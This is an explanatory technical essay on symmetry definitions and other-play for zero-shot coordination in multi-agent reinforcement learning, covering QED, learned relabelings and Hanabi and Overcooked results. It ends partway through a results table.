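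A simulator can avoid this problem by recording the full state and everyone's actions. Given the animal, the signal and the guess, the reward no longer depends on any convention. For example, guessing cat when the animal is a cat earns 10 after either signal. But a pair that has settled on "on means cat" never sends "off" when the animal is a cat, so someone has to make the agents explore such combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents, and five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

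Separate training runs are an easier source of variety. If about half of the runs settle on "on means cat" and the rest on "on means dog", Bob's pooled records contain both guesses after both signals, all with a reward of 10. Swapping "on" and "off" then passes the test, because the runs have broken the symmetry differently. Bullard and colleagues' QED algorithm also relies on differences between runs, but it compares the trained policies instead of the records.

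## Must a relabeling preserve the rules, or only the return?

An environment symmetry must preserve every transition, observation and reward. Coordination requires less, because cooperating agents only want a high total reward. Two conventions can be equally good but incompatible even when the rules differ slightly between them. No environment symmetry then turns one convention into the other, so other-play over the environment symmetries doesn't stop agents from adopting incompatible conventions. Researchers have proposed two looser definitions of symmetry, one based on the values of all policies and the other on the best policies alone.

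### Three definitions

Wang and Lawry look at how well policies do. Let $V^\pi_t(s, \tau)$ be the expected reward from time $t$ onwards if the environment is in state $s$, the agents have the joint history $\tau$, and they all follow $\pi$. A relabeling $\phi$ is a policy-evaluation symmetry if

$$V^{\phi(\pi)}_t(\phi(s), \phi(\tau)) = V^{\pi}_t(s, \tau)$$

for every policy, time, state and joint history. In other words, relabeling a policy and then working out its values gives the same result as working out the values first and then relabeling them. The condition covers every combination of state and history, including combinations that can never occur in play.

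*Expected Return Symmetries* uses only policies of a particular kind. A Boltzmann policy with temperature $\alpha > 0$ satisfies

$$\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i) = \frac{\exp\left(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i)/\alpha\right)}{\sum_{b^i} \exp\left(Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, b^i)/\alpha\right)}$$

where $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i)$ is the expected future reward if agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ after history $\tau^i$ and everyone otherwise follows $\pi$. Better actions get higher probabilities, and a lower temperature makes the preference sharper. The equation is circular, because the values on the right depend on the policy on the left. A task can therefore have several Boltzmann policies at the same temperature. Let $\Pi^\alpha_*$ be the set of those with the highest self-play return. An expected return symmetry is a relabeling that turns every policy in $\Pi^\alpha_*$ into a policy in $\Pi^\alpha_*$.

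| | What stays the same | Policies considered | Depends on a temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment symmetry | Each transition, observation and reward | None | No |
| Policy-evaluation symmetry | Expected future reward at every state and history | All | No |
| Expected return symmetry | The set of best Boltzmann policies | The best Boltzmann policies | Yes |

Wang and Lawry developed their definition to decide when two agents have interchangeable roles, so their relabelings can also exchange agents. They count two agents as the same type if some policy-evaluation symmetry turns one into the other. Agents that share a reward can still be different types. If each player chooses 0 or 1 and the team's reward is player 1's number, player 2 has no influence, so no renaming can exchange the two. How the team combines individual rewards also matters. Players who each earn their own number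 are interchangeable, but not if the team reward counts player 1's number three times as heavily as player 2's. Wang and Lawry do not offer an algorithm for finding these symmetries.

### Why Boltzmann policies?

Requiring only that a relabeling preserve the return of the best policies, with no mention of randomness, would be simpler, but it would allow harmful relabelings. In the game in which Alice signals an animal to Bob, she never shows him the animal once the pair has settled on "on means cat", so his response to seeing it has no effect on their score. A relabeling could then swap "cat" and "dog" in what Bob sees when Alice shows him the animal, but not in his guesses, and the return would still be 10. Other-play with that relabeling would train Alice with partners who look at a cat and say "dog", so she would learn to avoid showing the animal, which is the safe option in this game.

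The policies therefore have to try every action sometimes. A common approach is to give all actions except the best one the same small probability. But then any two inferior actions can swap names without changing the return, as an appendix to *Expected Return Symmetries* points out. With a partner who shares her convention, Alice earns 10 by signalling, 7 by showing the animal and 1 by ending the game. The last two actions would look interchangeable despite their different returns. A Boltzmann policy with temperature 1 instead shows the animal about $e^{6} \approx 400$ times as often as it ends the game. Swapping the two actions gives a policy whose action probabilities no longer match its action values, so the definition rules the swap out.

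Boltzmann policies are also roughly what a standard training method produces. Many algorithms add a bonus for randomness, so that after each history the agent maximizes

$$\sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)\, Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i) - \alpha \sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i) \log \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i).$$

If we hold the values fixed and set the derivative to zero, $\log \pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)$ equals $Q^i_\pi(\tau^i, a^i)/\alpha$ plus a constant, which is the Boltzmann formula. Real training only approximates this because the value estimates keep changing while the policy learns.

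### Which definition includes which?

Every environment symmetry is a policy-evaluation symmetry. Wang and Lawry prove this by working backwards from the end of an episode, where all remaining values are zero. If the values match at one step, the equations for transitions, observations and rewards imply that they also match at the step before.

The converse fails because different rules can produce the same averages. In Wang and Lawry's counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the next state is worth 0, 1 or 2. If agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1, the three states are equally likely. If they choose the reverse, the probabilities are 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12. The average worth is 1 in both cases, and the agents' next observations have the same overall probabilities. Exchanging the agents therefore changes the transition rule but not the expected value of any policy. As Wang and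 Lawry note, a method that also measured risk could distinguish the two cases.

*Expected Return Symmetries* also states that every environment symmetry is an expected return symmetry. This is true only if environment symmetries must preserve the starting-state probabilities, which that paper's definition doesn't require. Suppose two players guess the result of a hidden coin toss that lands heads 90% of the time, and each correct guess earns the team 1. Swapping heads and tails in both the states and the guesses preserves the transition, observation and reward rules. But it turns "both always guess heads", which earns 1.8 on average, into "both always guess tails", which earns 0.2. The best Boltzmann policy favours heads, so the swap is not an expected return symmetry. It is still a policy-evaluation symmetry, because that definition compares values state by state and ignores how often each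 state comes first.

Forkel and colleagues add a condition on starting states that excludes the coin swap and makes the claim true. A relabeling that meets this condition preserves all the action values, so Boltzmann policies remain Boltzmann policies. It also preserves their returns, so the best ones remain the best.

Neither of the two looser definitions implies the other, even for relabelings that preserve the starting probabilities. Wang and Lawry prove this with one counterexample in each direction.

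The counterexample for expected return symmetry is a matching game. Two players each choose one of two actions and earn a small reward if they match. Suppose the reward and the temperature are both 1. If one player chooses action 1 with probability 0.9, the Boltzmann formula has the other choose it with probability only 0.69. The reply to 0.69 is 0.59, then 0.55, and so on towards 0.5. At this temperature, players are too random to sustain a convention, so the only Boltzmann policy is for both to toss a coin. Swapping the action names for just one player leaves this policy unchanged, so the swap counts as an expected return symmetry. But it is not a policy-evaluation symmetry, because two players who always take action 1 earn 1 before the swap and never match after it. The choice of temperature can therefore determine which relabelings count as expected return symmetries.

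The other counterexample relabels one agent's observations. In a simple game that illustrates it, a box contains a prize worth 10 in 20% of episodes. A lamp shows red or green with equal probability if the prize is there, and always green if the box is empty. One player sees the lamp and decides whether to open the box, while the partner has nothing to do.

| Lamp | How often | Chance of a prize | Expected reward for opening |
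|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| Green | 90% | 11% | 1.1 |

Opening the box only after red earns 10 in a tenth of episodes, or 1 on average. Opening only after green also earns 1 on average, because half of all prizes come with a green lamp. Swapping the colours therefore never changes a policy's value, which makes the swap a policy-evaluation symmetry. But a Boltzmann policy with temperature 1 opens the box almost always after red and 75% of the time after green. The swapped policy opens it almost always after green and 75% of the time after red, even though a prize is less likely after green. It earns the same return but is no longer a Boltzmann policy, so the swap is not an expected return symmetry.

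The name "expected return symmetry" is therefore slightly misleading, because preserving the return is not enough. Wang and Lawry give the exact extra condition for a policy-evaluation symmetry that preserves the starting probabilities. For each best Boltzmann policy and each local history, the relabeling may change the actions' values only if it changes them all by the same amount, which cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. This condition fails in the lamp game, where opening the box beats leaving it shut by 10 after red but by 1.1 after green.

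### What does other-play need from a group?

Other-play can use any group of relabelings, whichever definition produced it. It trains an agent to work with every policy in its own equivalence class. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes two demands on the group:

- **Diversity.** The class of a good policy should contain the different conventions that a partner might bring.
- **Optimality.** Every policy in that class should be about as good as the original, since a sensible partner would not use a bad one.

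These demands conflict. At one extreme, the group contains only the identity, so each policy is alone in its class and other-play is the same as self-play. At the other extreme, the group contains every permutation of the set of policies, so all policies belong to one class and the agent learns the best response to a partner that behaves at random.

The table compares the two extremes with the environment symmetries in Forkel and colleagues' version of the animal game, where the penalty for showing the animal is 3.

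| Group used for other-play | What Alice learns | Average return with a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | Signal, using her own convention | 0 |
| Environment symmetries | Show the animal | 7 |
| All permutations of policies | End the game | 1 |

If the identity is the only relabeling allowed, matches and clashes cancel out. If all permutations are allowed, Alice has to expect Bob to choose at random among "cat", "dog" and declining to guess, even after he has seen the animal. Showing him the animal would then give an expected return of −3 + (10 − 10 + 1)/3, or about −2.7, so she ends the game for a reward of 1.

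If a group met both demands perfectly, all the best other-play policies would belong to a single class. An agent's other-play score in training would then equal its expected score with a partner from another run. But meeting both demands is not enough. A designer could pick one excellent policy and use the group of all permutations of policies that leave it unchanged. That policy would be alone in its class, and in most tasks it would be the only best other-play policy, so the group would meet both demands. Choosing the group this way amounts to agreeing on a convention in advance, which zero-shot coordination forbids. *Expected Return Symmetries* therefore requires a general method for choosing the group that is not tailored to a particular task.

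The paper argues that its recipe strikes a good balance between variety and optimality. The best policies for a task can differ in more than their labels, so a group that connects them should produce more varied classes than the environment symmetries do. The case for optimality is weaker. The definition covers only the policies that are best in self-play, but other-play often chooses a different policy, such as showing the animal. The definition doesn't guarantee that a relabeling keeps such a policy good, so the paper relies on a measurement in Hanabi as evidence that it does.

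The paper notes that even its broader definition keeps the "repeat" and "switch" conventions of Treutlein and colleagues' two-round game in separate classes, because no renaming of actions and observations turns one into the other.

### The cat and dog example

To show that the broader definition makes a difference, the 2025 conference version of *Expected Return Symmetries* used another variant of the animal game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and chooses one of four actions:

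- turn a light on, which pays 0.01;
- turn the light off, which pays 0;
- remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, which costs 5;
- end the game, which pays 1.

Bob earns 10 for correctly guessing "cat", 11 for correctly guessing "dog" and 0.5 for declining to guess. A wrong guess costs 10.

The paper states that this game has no environment symmetry except the identity "due to the different rewards for cat/dog". Other-play over the environment symmetries is therefore ordinary self-play, and separate runs could give the light opposite meanings. If the two animals are equally likely, either convention earns about 10.5 when the players share it and about −10 when they do not, which averages to about 0.3. Removing the barrier earns 5.5 with any partner who names what he sees. According to the paper, expected return symmetries map one convention to the other, so other-play over these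 symmetries leads Alice to remove the barrier.

The symmetry is missing because of the 0.01 reward for turning the light on, not because the animals have different rewards. Suppose we swap only "on" and "off", in Alice's actions and in what Bob sees. A correct "cat" still earns 10 and a correct "dog" still earns 11, because the animals keep their names. Bob's observations follow the same rules as before. Only the 0.01 reward changes. Without it, the swap would be an environment symmetry that exchanges the conventions, as it is in Forkel and colleagues' version, where the signals earn nothing. Ordinary other-play could then solve the game.

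Because of the same 0.01, swapping on and off is not an expected return symmetry under the exact definition either, even though that definition is broader. Suppose Alice follows the convention "on means dog" and sees a dog. Turning the light on is worth about 5.01 more than removing the barrier, and her Boltzmann probabilities reflect that gap. After the swap, she turns the light off with the probability she used to give to turning it on, but the gap is 0.01 smaller, so her probabilities no longer match her action values. Swapping the animals instead also fails, because it changes the value of a correct guess by 1 but not the payment for ending the game, so the gaps between Alice's actions change by even more.

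A program that estimates returns from sampled games would never detect such a small mismatch. The swapped policy gets almost exactly the same return as the original, and treating the signals as interchangeable is clearly useful here. The example therefore supports looking for approximate symmetries, but it does not show that the two exact definitions differ.

### A game where only the path changes

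The current version of *Expected Return Symmetries* replaces the animal game with a two-step coordination game, which it describes as a "clean separation" from environment symmetries. The passage introducing the new game doesn't explain the change, but the flaw in the old example may have been the reason.

In the new game, two players each choose action 0 or action 1, and their choices in the first step settle everything.

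| First choices | Reward in step 1 | Reward in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both choose 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Different actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two actions for both players is not an environment symmetry, because choosing 0 together leads to a different state from choosing 1 together. Renaming those states as well would make the transitions match, but the rewards would still differ, since one pair of choices earns its reward immediately and the other a step later.

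The totals, however, are symmetric. If the partner chooses 0 with probability $q$, then action 0 is worth $q$ and action 1 is worth $1 - q$. In a Boltzmann policy, both players choose 0 with the same probability $x$, which satisfies

$$x = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(2x - 1)/\alpha\right)}.$$

At temperature 0.25, this equation has three solutions, at about 0.979, 0.5 and 0.021. The outer two are the conventions "usually choose 0" and "usually choose 1". Players who share a convention match with probability

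$$0.9788^2 + 0.0212^2 \approx 0.958,$$

which is also their self-play return. Coin-tossing returns only 0.5, so the best Boltzmann policies are the two conventions. The swap turns each into the other, which makes it an expected return symmetry. If players with opposite conventions meet, they match with probability

$$2 \times 0.9788 \times 0.0212 \approx 0.042.$$

This is the cross-play return between the two conventions. At temperatures of 0.5 and above, only coin-tossing remains, for the same reason as in the matching game.

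Swapping the actions also preserves the return of every other policy in this game, but it is not a policy-evaluation symmetry. Wang and Lawry's definition of that symmetry covers situations that never arise, such as being in the starting state with only one step left. There, choosing 0 together would still earn a reward of 1, but choosing 1 together would earn nothing, because the game would end before the reward arrived. This difference doesn't affect agents that always start at the beginning of the game. The definition is useful for comparing the structure of tasks, but here it excludes a relabeling that connects two incompatible conventions.

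### Should strangers use the timing?

The two conventions give the same total reward, but one gives it earlier, and anyone who knows the rules can see which. If every designer added the instruction "when conventions are equally good, choose the one that gives its reward sooner", all their agents would choose action 0 and earn 1 in every game. An agent that treats the actions as interchangeable gives up this way to coordinate.

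Suppose the players choose action 0 with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their return is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ with the partner unchanged and $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$ with the partner's actions swapped. These add up to 1, so the other-play objective, their average, is ½ for every policy and does not favour any of them. If separate runs are equally likely to favour either action, strangers average 0.5, half of what they could get by using the timing.

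Ordinary self-play might even do better. Suppose its training favours early rewards, so that 90% of runs settle on action 0. Two agents from different runs then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Treating the actions as equivalent would lose that advantage.

Defenders of the broader definition can reply that the designers have no shared instruction to prefer earlier payments. The rule "choose the one that pays later" would work just as well if everyone followed it, and so would many other rules. Forkel and colleagues make a similar argument about the two risky actions in the three-action matrix game. On this view, agents can't use a visible difference to coordinate unless they agree on what to do with it.

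This reply is weaker for the two-step game than for the matrix game, where the risky actions differ only in name. In the two-step game, a general preference for early rewards would be enough to rule out the swap. Such a preference is not tailored to one task, so it does not break the restriction that *Expected Return Symmetries* places on the choice of a group. Many learning algorithms already include this preference as a discount factor below 1, and the paper uses 0.99 to train its agents for Hanabi and OvercookedV2. With that discount, a reward in the second step is worth 0.99 times the same reward in the first. The convention "usually choose 0" then becomes the single best Boltzmann policy, and the swap is no longer an expected return symmetry.

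Whether to ignore the timing depends on what partners are likely to do. Suppose the game also had a safe action that gave a reward of 0.6 whatever the partner did. If a fraction $r$ of partners chose action 0 because its reward comes earlier, and the rest chose between actions 0 and 1 at random, taking action 0 would give an average reward of $r + (1 - r)/2$. The safe action would be better only if $r$ were below 0.2. An agent that treats the conventions as equivalent would always take the safe action, even if all its partners chose action 0.

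## Can agents discover relabelings from the policies they have trained?

In the three-action matrix game, some training runs settle on action 1 and others on action 2. Comparing a policy of each kind shows that swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 turns one policy into the other. This comparison doesn't require a list of symmetries. Two published methods build on this idea by training several policies, looking for relabelings that turn good policies into other good ones, and using those relabelings for other-play.

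Bullard and colleagues explain why this should work. If $\pi$ is a best policy and $\phi$ is an environment symmetry, then $\phi(\pi)$ is also a best policy, so a learning algorithm with no bias towards particular labels is equally likely to produce either. If ten runs of the matrix game each settle on action 1 or action 2 with equal probability, the probability that they all agree is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 512, so ten runs will almost always reveal the swap.

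Real learning algorithms may favour some labels, so some conventions may never appear in an agent's own runs. This does little harm if the partner uses the same program, because the partner's runs will rarely produce those conventions either. The risk is greater if another team wrote the partner's program and it has different biases.

### Comparing finished policies

Bullard and colleagues' method from 2021, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), compares policies directly. It keeps a list of relabelings, which at first contains only the identity, and repeats these steps:

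1. Train a set of joint policies with other-play over the current list. In the first round, this is the same as self-play.
2. Pair agents from different runs. If their cross-play return is within a small margin of their self-play return, stop.
3. Otherwise, take each pair of joint policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ and learn the relabeling that makes $\pi_j$ behave as much like $\pi_i$ as possible.
4. Add the relabeling to the list if the remaining difference is below a threshold.

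The measure of difference in step 3 is

$$L(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_i}\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_i(a \mid \tau) \,\|\, \pi_j(\phi(a) \mid \phi(\tau))\big).$$

The average covers the histories $\tau$ that arise when $\pi_i$ plays. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

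The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. Suppose players from one run take action 1 with probability 0.98 and action 2 with probability 0.02, while players from another run do the reverse. The divergence between them is 0.96 × log 49, or about 3.7. Swapping the two actions in one of the runs reduces it to zero, so QED would add the swap to its list.

The loss contains no rewards, so QED has to assume that both policies are close to optimal. Two runs stuck in different poor policies might match under a relabeling that has nothing to do with the task. Bullard and colleagues warn that poor policies can lead QED to learn the wrong equivalence classes, and they kept only the best 10% in their experiments.

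### A game with costly messages

Bullard and colleagues tested QED on a referential game, in which a sender sees a goal and sends a message, and a receiver names the goal from the message. They imagine the sender as a robot that signals its goal by moving to a spot on a grid, and the receiver as a camera that tries to infer the goal from the move. Longer moves use more energy. The five goals follow a Zipf distribution, with frequencies of about 44%, 22%, 15%, 11% and 9%.

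Message costs and goal frequencies allow strangers to coordinate. Anyone who knows the rules can work out that total cost is lowest when the most common goal gets the lowest-cost message, the next most common goal gets the next lowest, and so on.

The simpler version of the game has ten messages, all with different costs, so there is only one best protocol. The harder version has 17 messages. One is the cheapest, and the other 16 form four groups of four, with the same cost within each group. Reshuffling the messages within their groups does not change the game, which gives $(4!)^4 = 331{,}776$ environment symmetries.

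In the harder version, the protocol that works best between training partners works badly with strangers. Partners can use the lowest-energy message for the most common goal and the four messages in the next-lowest-energy group for the other four goals. There are 24 ways to assign those four messages, and each run picks one by chance. Other-play with the true symmetries instead treats each group as a single message. That leaves five distinguishable messages, one for each energy level, which the agents can match to the five goals in order. This protocol uses more energy, but strangers can understand it.

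The game also shows why QED repeats its search. If training always found the best protocol, the first round would reveal only that the messages in the second-cheapest group are interchangeable. The next policies would use that whole group for the second goal and assign messages from the third group to the remaining goals, again by chance, so each round would reveal one more group of interchangeable messages.

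The table shows the average probability that the receiver gives to the correct goal, over ten pairs of agents.

| Training method | 10 messages, training partner | 10 messages, new partner | 17 messages, training partner | 17 messages, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Self-play, best policies only | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Other-play with the true symmetries | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
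| QED | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

QED matches other-play in both versions without being given the symmetries. For comparison, a receiver that ignores the message and always names the most common goal would score 0.44.

Arbitrary labels explain only some of the failures of self-play. The ten-message game has no interchangeable messages, yet the score with new partners is only 0.42, because some runs get stuck in poor protocols. Keeping only the best policies solves that problem. In the 17-message game, the same selection yields only 0.57, about what chance assignments would produce. New partners agree on the most common goal, which comes up 44% of the time, and have a one-in-four chance of agreeing on each of the others, so the expected score is 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.58.

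### When correct symmetries leave nothing to say

Bullard and colleagues also ran QED on the 17-message game without the differences in cost, without the differences in frequency, and without either.

| | Equally frequent goals | Unevenly frequent goals |
|---|---|---|
| Free messages | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Costly messages | 0.20 | 0.93 |

If all messages are free, they are all interchangeable, and a message from a stranger contains no information. The best the receiver can do is report how common each goal is. The average probability it gives to the correct goal is then the sum of the squared goal frequencies, about 0.28, which is close to the measured 0.27. Other-play has the same problem in the five-card game of Benintendi and colleagues.

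QED's stopping rule doesn't detect this kind of failure. Agents that communicate equally badly with every partner have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, so the algorithm stops. The rule tests whether agents from separate runs are compatible, so someone still has to check that those agents perform well.

QED can also find relabelings that are not environment symmetries, as it does when messages differ in cost and goals are equally frequent. Swapping a low-cost message for a high-cost one changes the reward in individual episodes, but if both messages stand for equally common goals, the average cost stays the same. Bullard and colleagues report that all the messages then end up in one equivalence class. These relabelings preserve the return of the best policies but not the rules of the environment.

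The KL loss can also leave it ambiguous which labels to swap. Suppose one run uses message A for goal 2 and message B for goal 3, and another run does the reverse. Swapping the two messages makes the policies match, but so does leaving the messages alone and swapping the two goals. Swapping the goals would ruin other-play, because each agent would train with partners that confuse goals 2 and 3, and would learn that telling them apart is impossible. The experiment avoids this problem because its other-play objective relabels messages but never goals, which means that people had already told the algorithm which labels might be arbitrary.

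The game is also very small. Each policy is a single-layer network, each episode has one message and one guess, and the program can calculate gradients exactly. In a long game such as Hanabi, two good policies may differ in hundreds of small ways unrelated to labels, so no relabeling would make them match closely.

### Learning a relabeling by playing with it

*Expected Return Symmetries* therefore uses the score as its test. A relabeled policy does not have to resemble any other policy, as long as it still plays well. The aim is to approximate expected return symmetries, the relabelings that map the set of best Boltzmann policies onto itself. The main algorithm has five steps:

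1. Train several joint policies with different random seeds, then freeze them so that they can no longer change.
2. Choose two actions for each player and swap their names.
3. Place a new network, the observation map, between the environment and the frozen policies. It changes what the policies see.
4. Let the relabeled policies play, and adjust the observation map by reinforcement learning to increase their return.
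5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other swaps, and keep the relabelings that give the highest average return.

The search maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \Pi'}[J(\phi(\pi))]$, where $\Pi'$ is the pool of frozen policies. This is effectively equivalent to the natural objective, minimizing the change in return $|J(\pi) - J(\phi(\pi))|$, because the frozen policies are already close to the best possible and a relabeling can hardly improve them.

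In Hanabi, for example, the program can discover a colour symmetry without being given any information about colours. It might swap the actions "hint red" and "hint blue". Whenever a frozen policy tries to hint red, it now hints blue, and the score falls sharply. The observation map can restore the score by exchanging red and blue in everything the players see. The policy then chooses "hint red" when its partner's useful cards are really blue, and the swapped action gives the correct hint.

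Fixing the action swap makes the search easier, because games usually have far fewer actions than observations. It also prevents the search from settling on the identity, which always preserves the return. In the two-step coordination game, where one convention earns its reward earlier than the other, the program learns the action relabeling instead of being given it, and the identity and the swap score equally well. The researchers had to add a small push away from the identity before the program settled on the swap.

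The pool needs several policies even though the algorithm never compares them. In the matrix game, suppose the pool contains only the policy "both always take action 1". Swapping actions 2 and 3 does not change its return, because it never takes either. If the pool also contains "both always take action 2", the same swap turns this second policy into "both always take action 3" and cuts its return from 2 to 1. The average over the pool falls to 1.5, while the correct swap of actions 1 and 2 keeps it at 2. Boltzmann policies help in a similar way, since they take each action some of the time.

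### Making the relabelings behave like a group

True symmetries form a group, but nothing in the basic objective guarantees this for learned relabelings. A second round of training therefore maximizes

$$(1-\lambda_1)\,J(\phi(\pi)) + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[J(\phi_i \circ \phi \circ \phi_j(\pi))\big] - \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(o, \phi(\phi(o)))^2\big].$$

The first term is the return, as before. In the second term, $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are relabelings from the first round, and the new relabeling must still work when the program applies it between them. In Hanabi, $\lambda_1$ is 0.65, so 65% of the training is on these combinations. In the third term, $d$ is a distance between observations. Swapping two actions twice restores their names, so applying the observation map twice should restore the observation.

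The researchers tested the Hanabi relabelings on six policies that were not used to learn them. With their original labels, comparable policies score 24.04. The last column shows how much an observation history changes, relative to its size, when the same map is applied twice.

| | One relabeling | Two in a row | Three in a row | Error after applying the map twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra terms | 22.88 | 21.10 | 20.36 | 31.4% |
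| With the extra terms | 23.32 | 22.16 | 20.94 | 16.7% |

The extra terms help, but a true symmetry would keep the score at 24.04 in every column and have no error. A single learned relabeling lowers the score by about 0.7 points and three in a row lower it by about 3, so the errors accumulate. For other-play, the score after one relabeling is the most relevant, since the program draws from a short list of learned relabelings and does not need to apply many in a row.

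### Matching one partner to another

A second version of the algorithm, closer to QED, takes two frozen policies, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, and learns the relabeling $\phi$ that maximizes the cross-play return between $\pi_i$ and $\phi(\pi_j)$. If the policies differ only in their labels, the right relabeling raises their cross-play return to the self-play level. The algorithm also learns the action relabeling, so nobody has to choose a swap in advance. But it works only if at least two policies in the pool are equivalent.

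A high score from this version is weaker evidence of a symmetry. A relabeling must be one-to-one, but the observation map in Hanabi and Overcooked is an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers, so it could merge two different observations into one. Such a network might make $\pi_j$ a better partner by changing how it plays, without renaming anything. The main algorithm discourages this with an inversion penalty, which the cross-play objective lacks.

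### The cost of searching

Two-player Hanabi has 20 actions, so there are 190 ways to swap two of them. If each player could have a different swap, a complete search would need 190 × 190 = 36,100 training runs. The researchers gave both players the same swap and tried a random 64 of the 190. Each of the final relabelings took 2.25 billion steps of play to train, so the 64 candidates required 144 billion steps for each agent, not counting the first round of relabelings or the other-play training that followed.

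The Overcooked experiment used the cross-play version with 12 frozen policies per agent, which makes 132 ordered pairs. Each pair took 150 million steps, for a total of about 20 billion. Gessler and colleagues trained their self-play agents on the same group of kitchens for 30 million steps, so learning one relabeling took five times as many steps as training one of those agents.

Even a complete search over swaps could miss important symmetries. A quarter-turn of the grid in Yokai renames many actions at once, and swapping only two of those actions would probably ruin the score. The search would then reject every step towards the quarter-turn. In that game, the quarter-turns mattered more than the colours. The cross-play version can represent such a relabeling, but it is not guaranteed to find it.

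Finding a relabeling may be difficult because the search is highly sensitive to its starting point. Every layer of the observation map starts as an identity matrix, so the map initially leaves observations almost unchanged. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes this choice as necessary. A rotation or reflection lies much further from this starting point than an exchange of two colours in Hanabi, because it moves nearly everything in the observation, while the exchange changes a limited part.

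### Three levers

In the simplest test, two players play two rounds of a game in which each chooses one of three levers. They earn a reward when their choices match, and after the first round each sees what the other chose. All six permutations of the levers are environment symmetries, and there are no other expected return symmetries, so the game tests whether the method can recover a known answer.

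With strangers, the best plan is to choose a lever at random in the first round. If the players match, they repeat their choice in the second round. Otherwise, both move to the lever that neither has used. They match with probability 1/3 in the first round and with certainty in the second. The paper gives the expected return as 4/3, which fits rewards of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (1/3 + 1 = 4/3). However, it describes the rewards as 1 and −1, which would give an expected return of 2/3.

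Each of five agents trained 20 policies and then tried all 1,296 (36 × 36) combinations of action and observation permutations for the two players. Each agent kept the six best, which were exactly the game's six symmetries. However, the game is small enough for an exhaustive search, and the researchers had set the number of relabelings to keep at six, the correct number. In a new task, an agent would not know how many to keep.

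### Hanabi

The Hanabi experiment compares three populations of five agents. All learned with independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard method in which each player adjusts its policy in small steps towards actions that did better than expected. One population used ordinary self-play, and another used other-play with all 120 colour permutations. Each agent in the third population trained a pool of six policies, learned relabelings and used the best 11 for other-play. The agents shared neither policies nor relabelings, as zero-shot coordination requires. In every population, each agent trained five final policies and used the one with the highest return.

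| Training | Self-play | Mean cross-play | Median cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 | 0.12 |
| Other-play with 120 known symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 | 8.14 |
| Other-play with 11 learned relabelings | 23.74 | 21.64 | 22.03 |

The learned relabelings raise cross-play scores from 4.02 to 21.64 and lower self-play scores by only 0.3 points. Surprisingly, 11 approximate relabelings do much better than the complete list of true symmetries. *Expected Return Symmetries* explains that the learned relabelings connect strategies that differ in more than colour, so agents prepare for a wider range of partners.

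Only 10 of the 190 possible swaps exchange two colour hints, so a random sample of 64 swaps contains three or four of these on average. Most of the 11 relabelings that an agent keeps therefore probably involve other actions. They could connect genuinely different strategies, as the paper proposes, or they could exchange actions that good players seldom need, such as discarding either of two cards in the middle of the hand. A swap of that second kind would preserve the score without revealing much about conventions.

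The researchers also checked that good other-play policies still score well after relabeling. Policies trained with one set of 11 relabelings had an average other-play score of 23.59, and relabeling them lowered it only to 23.34. Agents therefore did not have to prepare for bad partners. The cross-play score of 21.64 is about 2 points lower than the other-play score, which suggests that partners from other runs used some conventions that an agent's own 11 relabelings did not cover.

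At least one convention clearly survived in the agent with the best cross-play score, where a number hint fairly consistently meant "play your fifth card". The best agent trained with the colour symmetries used a similar convention, but less consistently. Learned relabelings may therefore help partly by steering separate runs towards the same convention, as well as by removing arbitrary ones.

### How strong was the comparison?

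The other-play baseline of 8.61 is low compared with Hu and colleagues' original other-play agents, which used a different learning method and scored 15.32, or 22.07 with an extra training task. Agents using the learned relabelings do about as well as the best of those earlier agents, which were given the colour symmetries. This is impressive for a method that has to discover its relabelings, but it doesn't show that learned relabelings are generally better than known ones.

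The self-play baseline of 4.02 greatly understates what ordinary training can achieve. Forkel and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Expected Return Symmetries*, later trained IPPO agents for two-player Hanabi without using any symmetries. With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, which gives a small reward for random behaviour, the agents averaged 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 increased the average to 24.45, nearly 3 points more than the learned relabelings achieved. This simple change also avoids the billions of steps spent searching for relabelings.

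The learned relabelings still preserved the scores of new policies, and other-play with them made agents from separate runs compatible. But Hanabi cross-play depends so heavily on training settings that a jump from 4.02 to 21.64 is weak evidence of how much the symmetries themselves contributed. A fairer test would add learned relabelings to a well-tuned baseline, preferably in a game such as Yokai, where more randomness alone does not solve the problem. Forkel and colleagues also point out that the learned symmetries are only approximate and that the algorithm is not guaranteed to find all of them.

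### Overcooked

The OvercookedV2 experiment used a kitchen called Grounded Coordination Simple, where each cook sees only two squares in every direction and the recipe can change after each delivery. Five agents trained with ordinary self-play. Five others each trained 12 policies, used the cross-play version of the algorithm to learn 16 relabelings, and then trained with other-play.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
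|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 162.33 | 6.74 | 155.59 |
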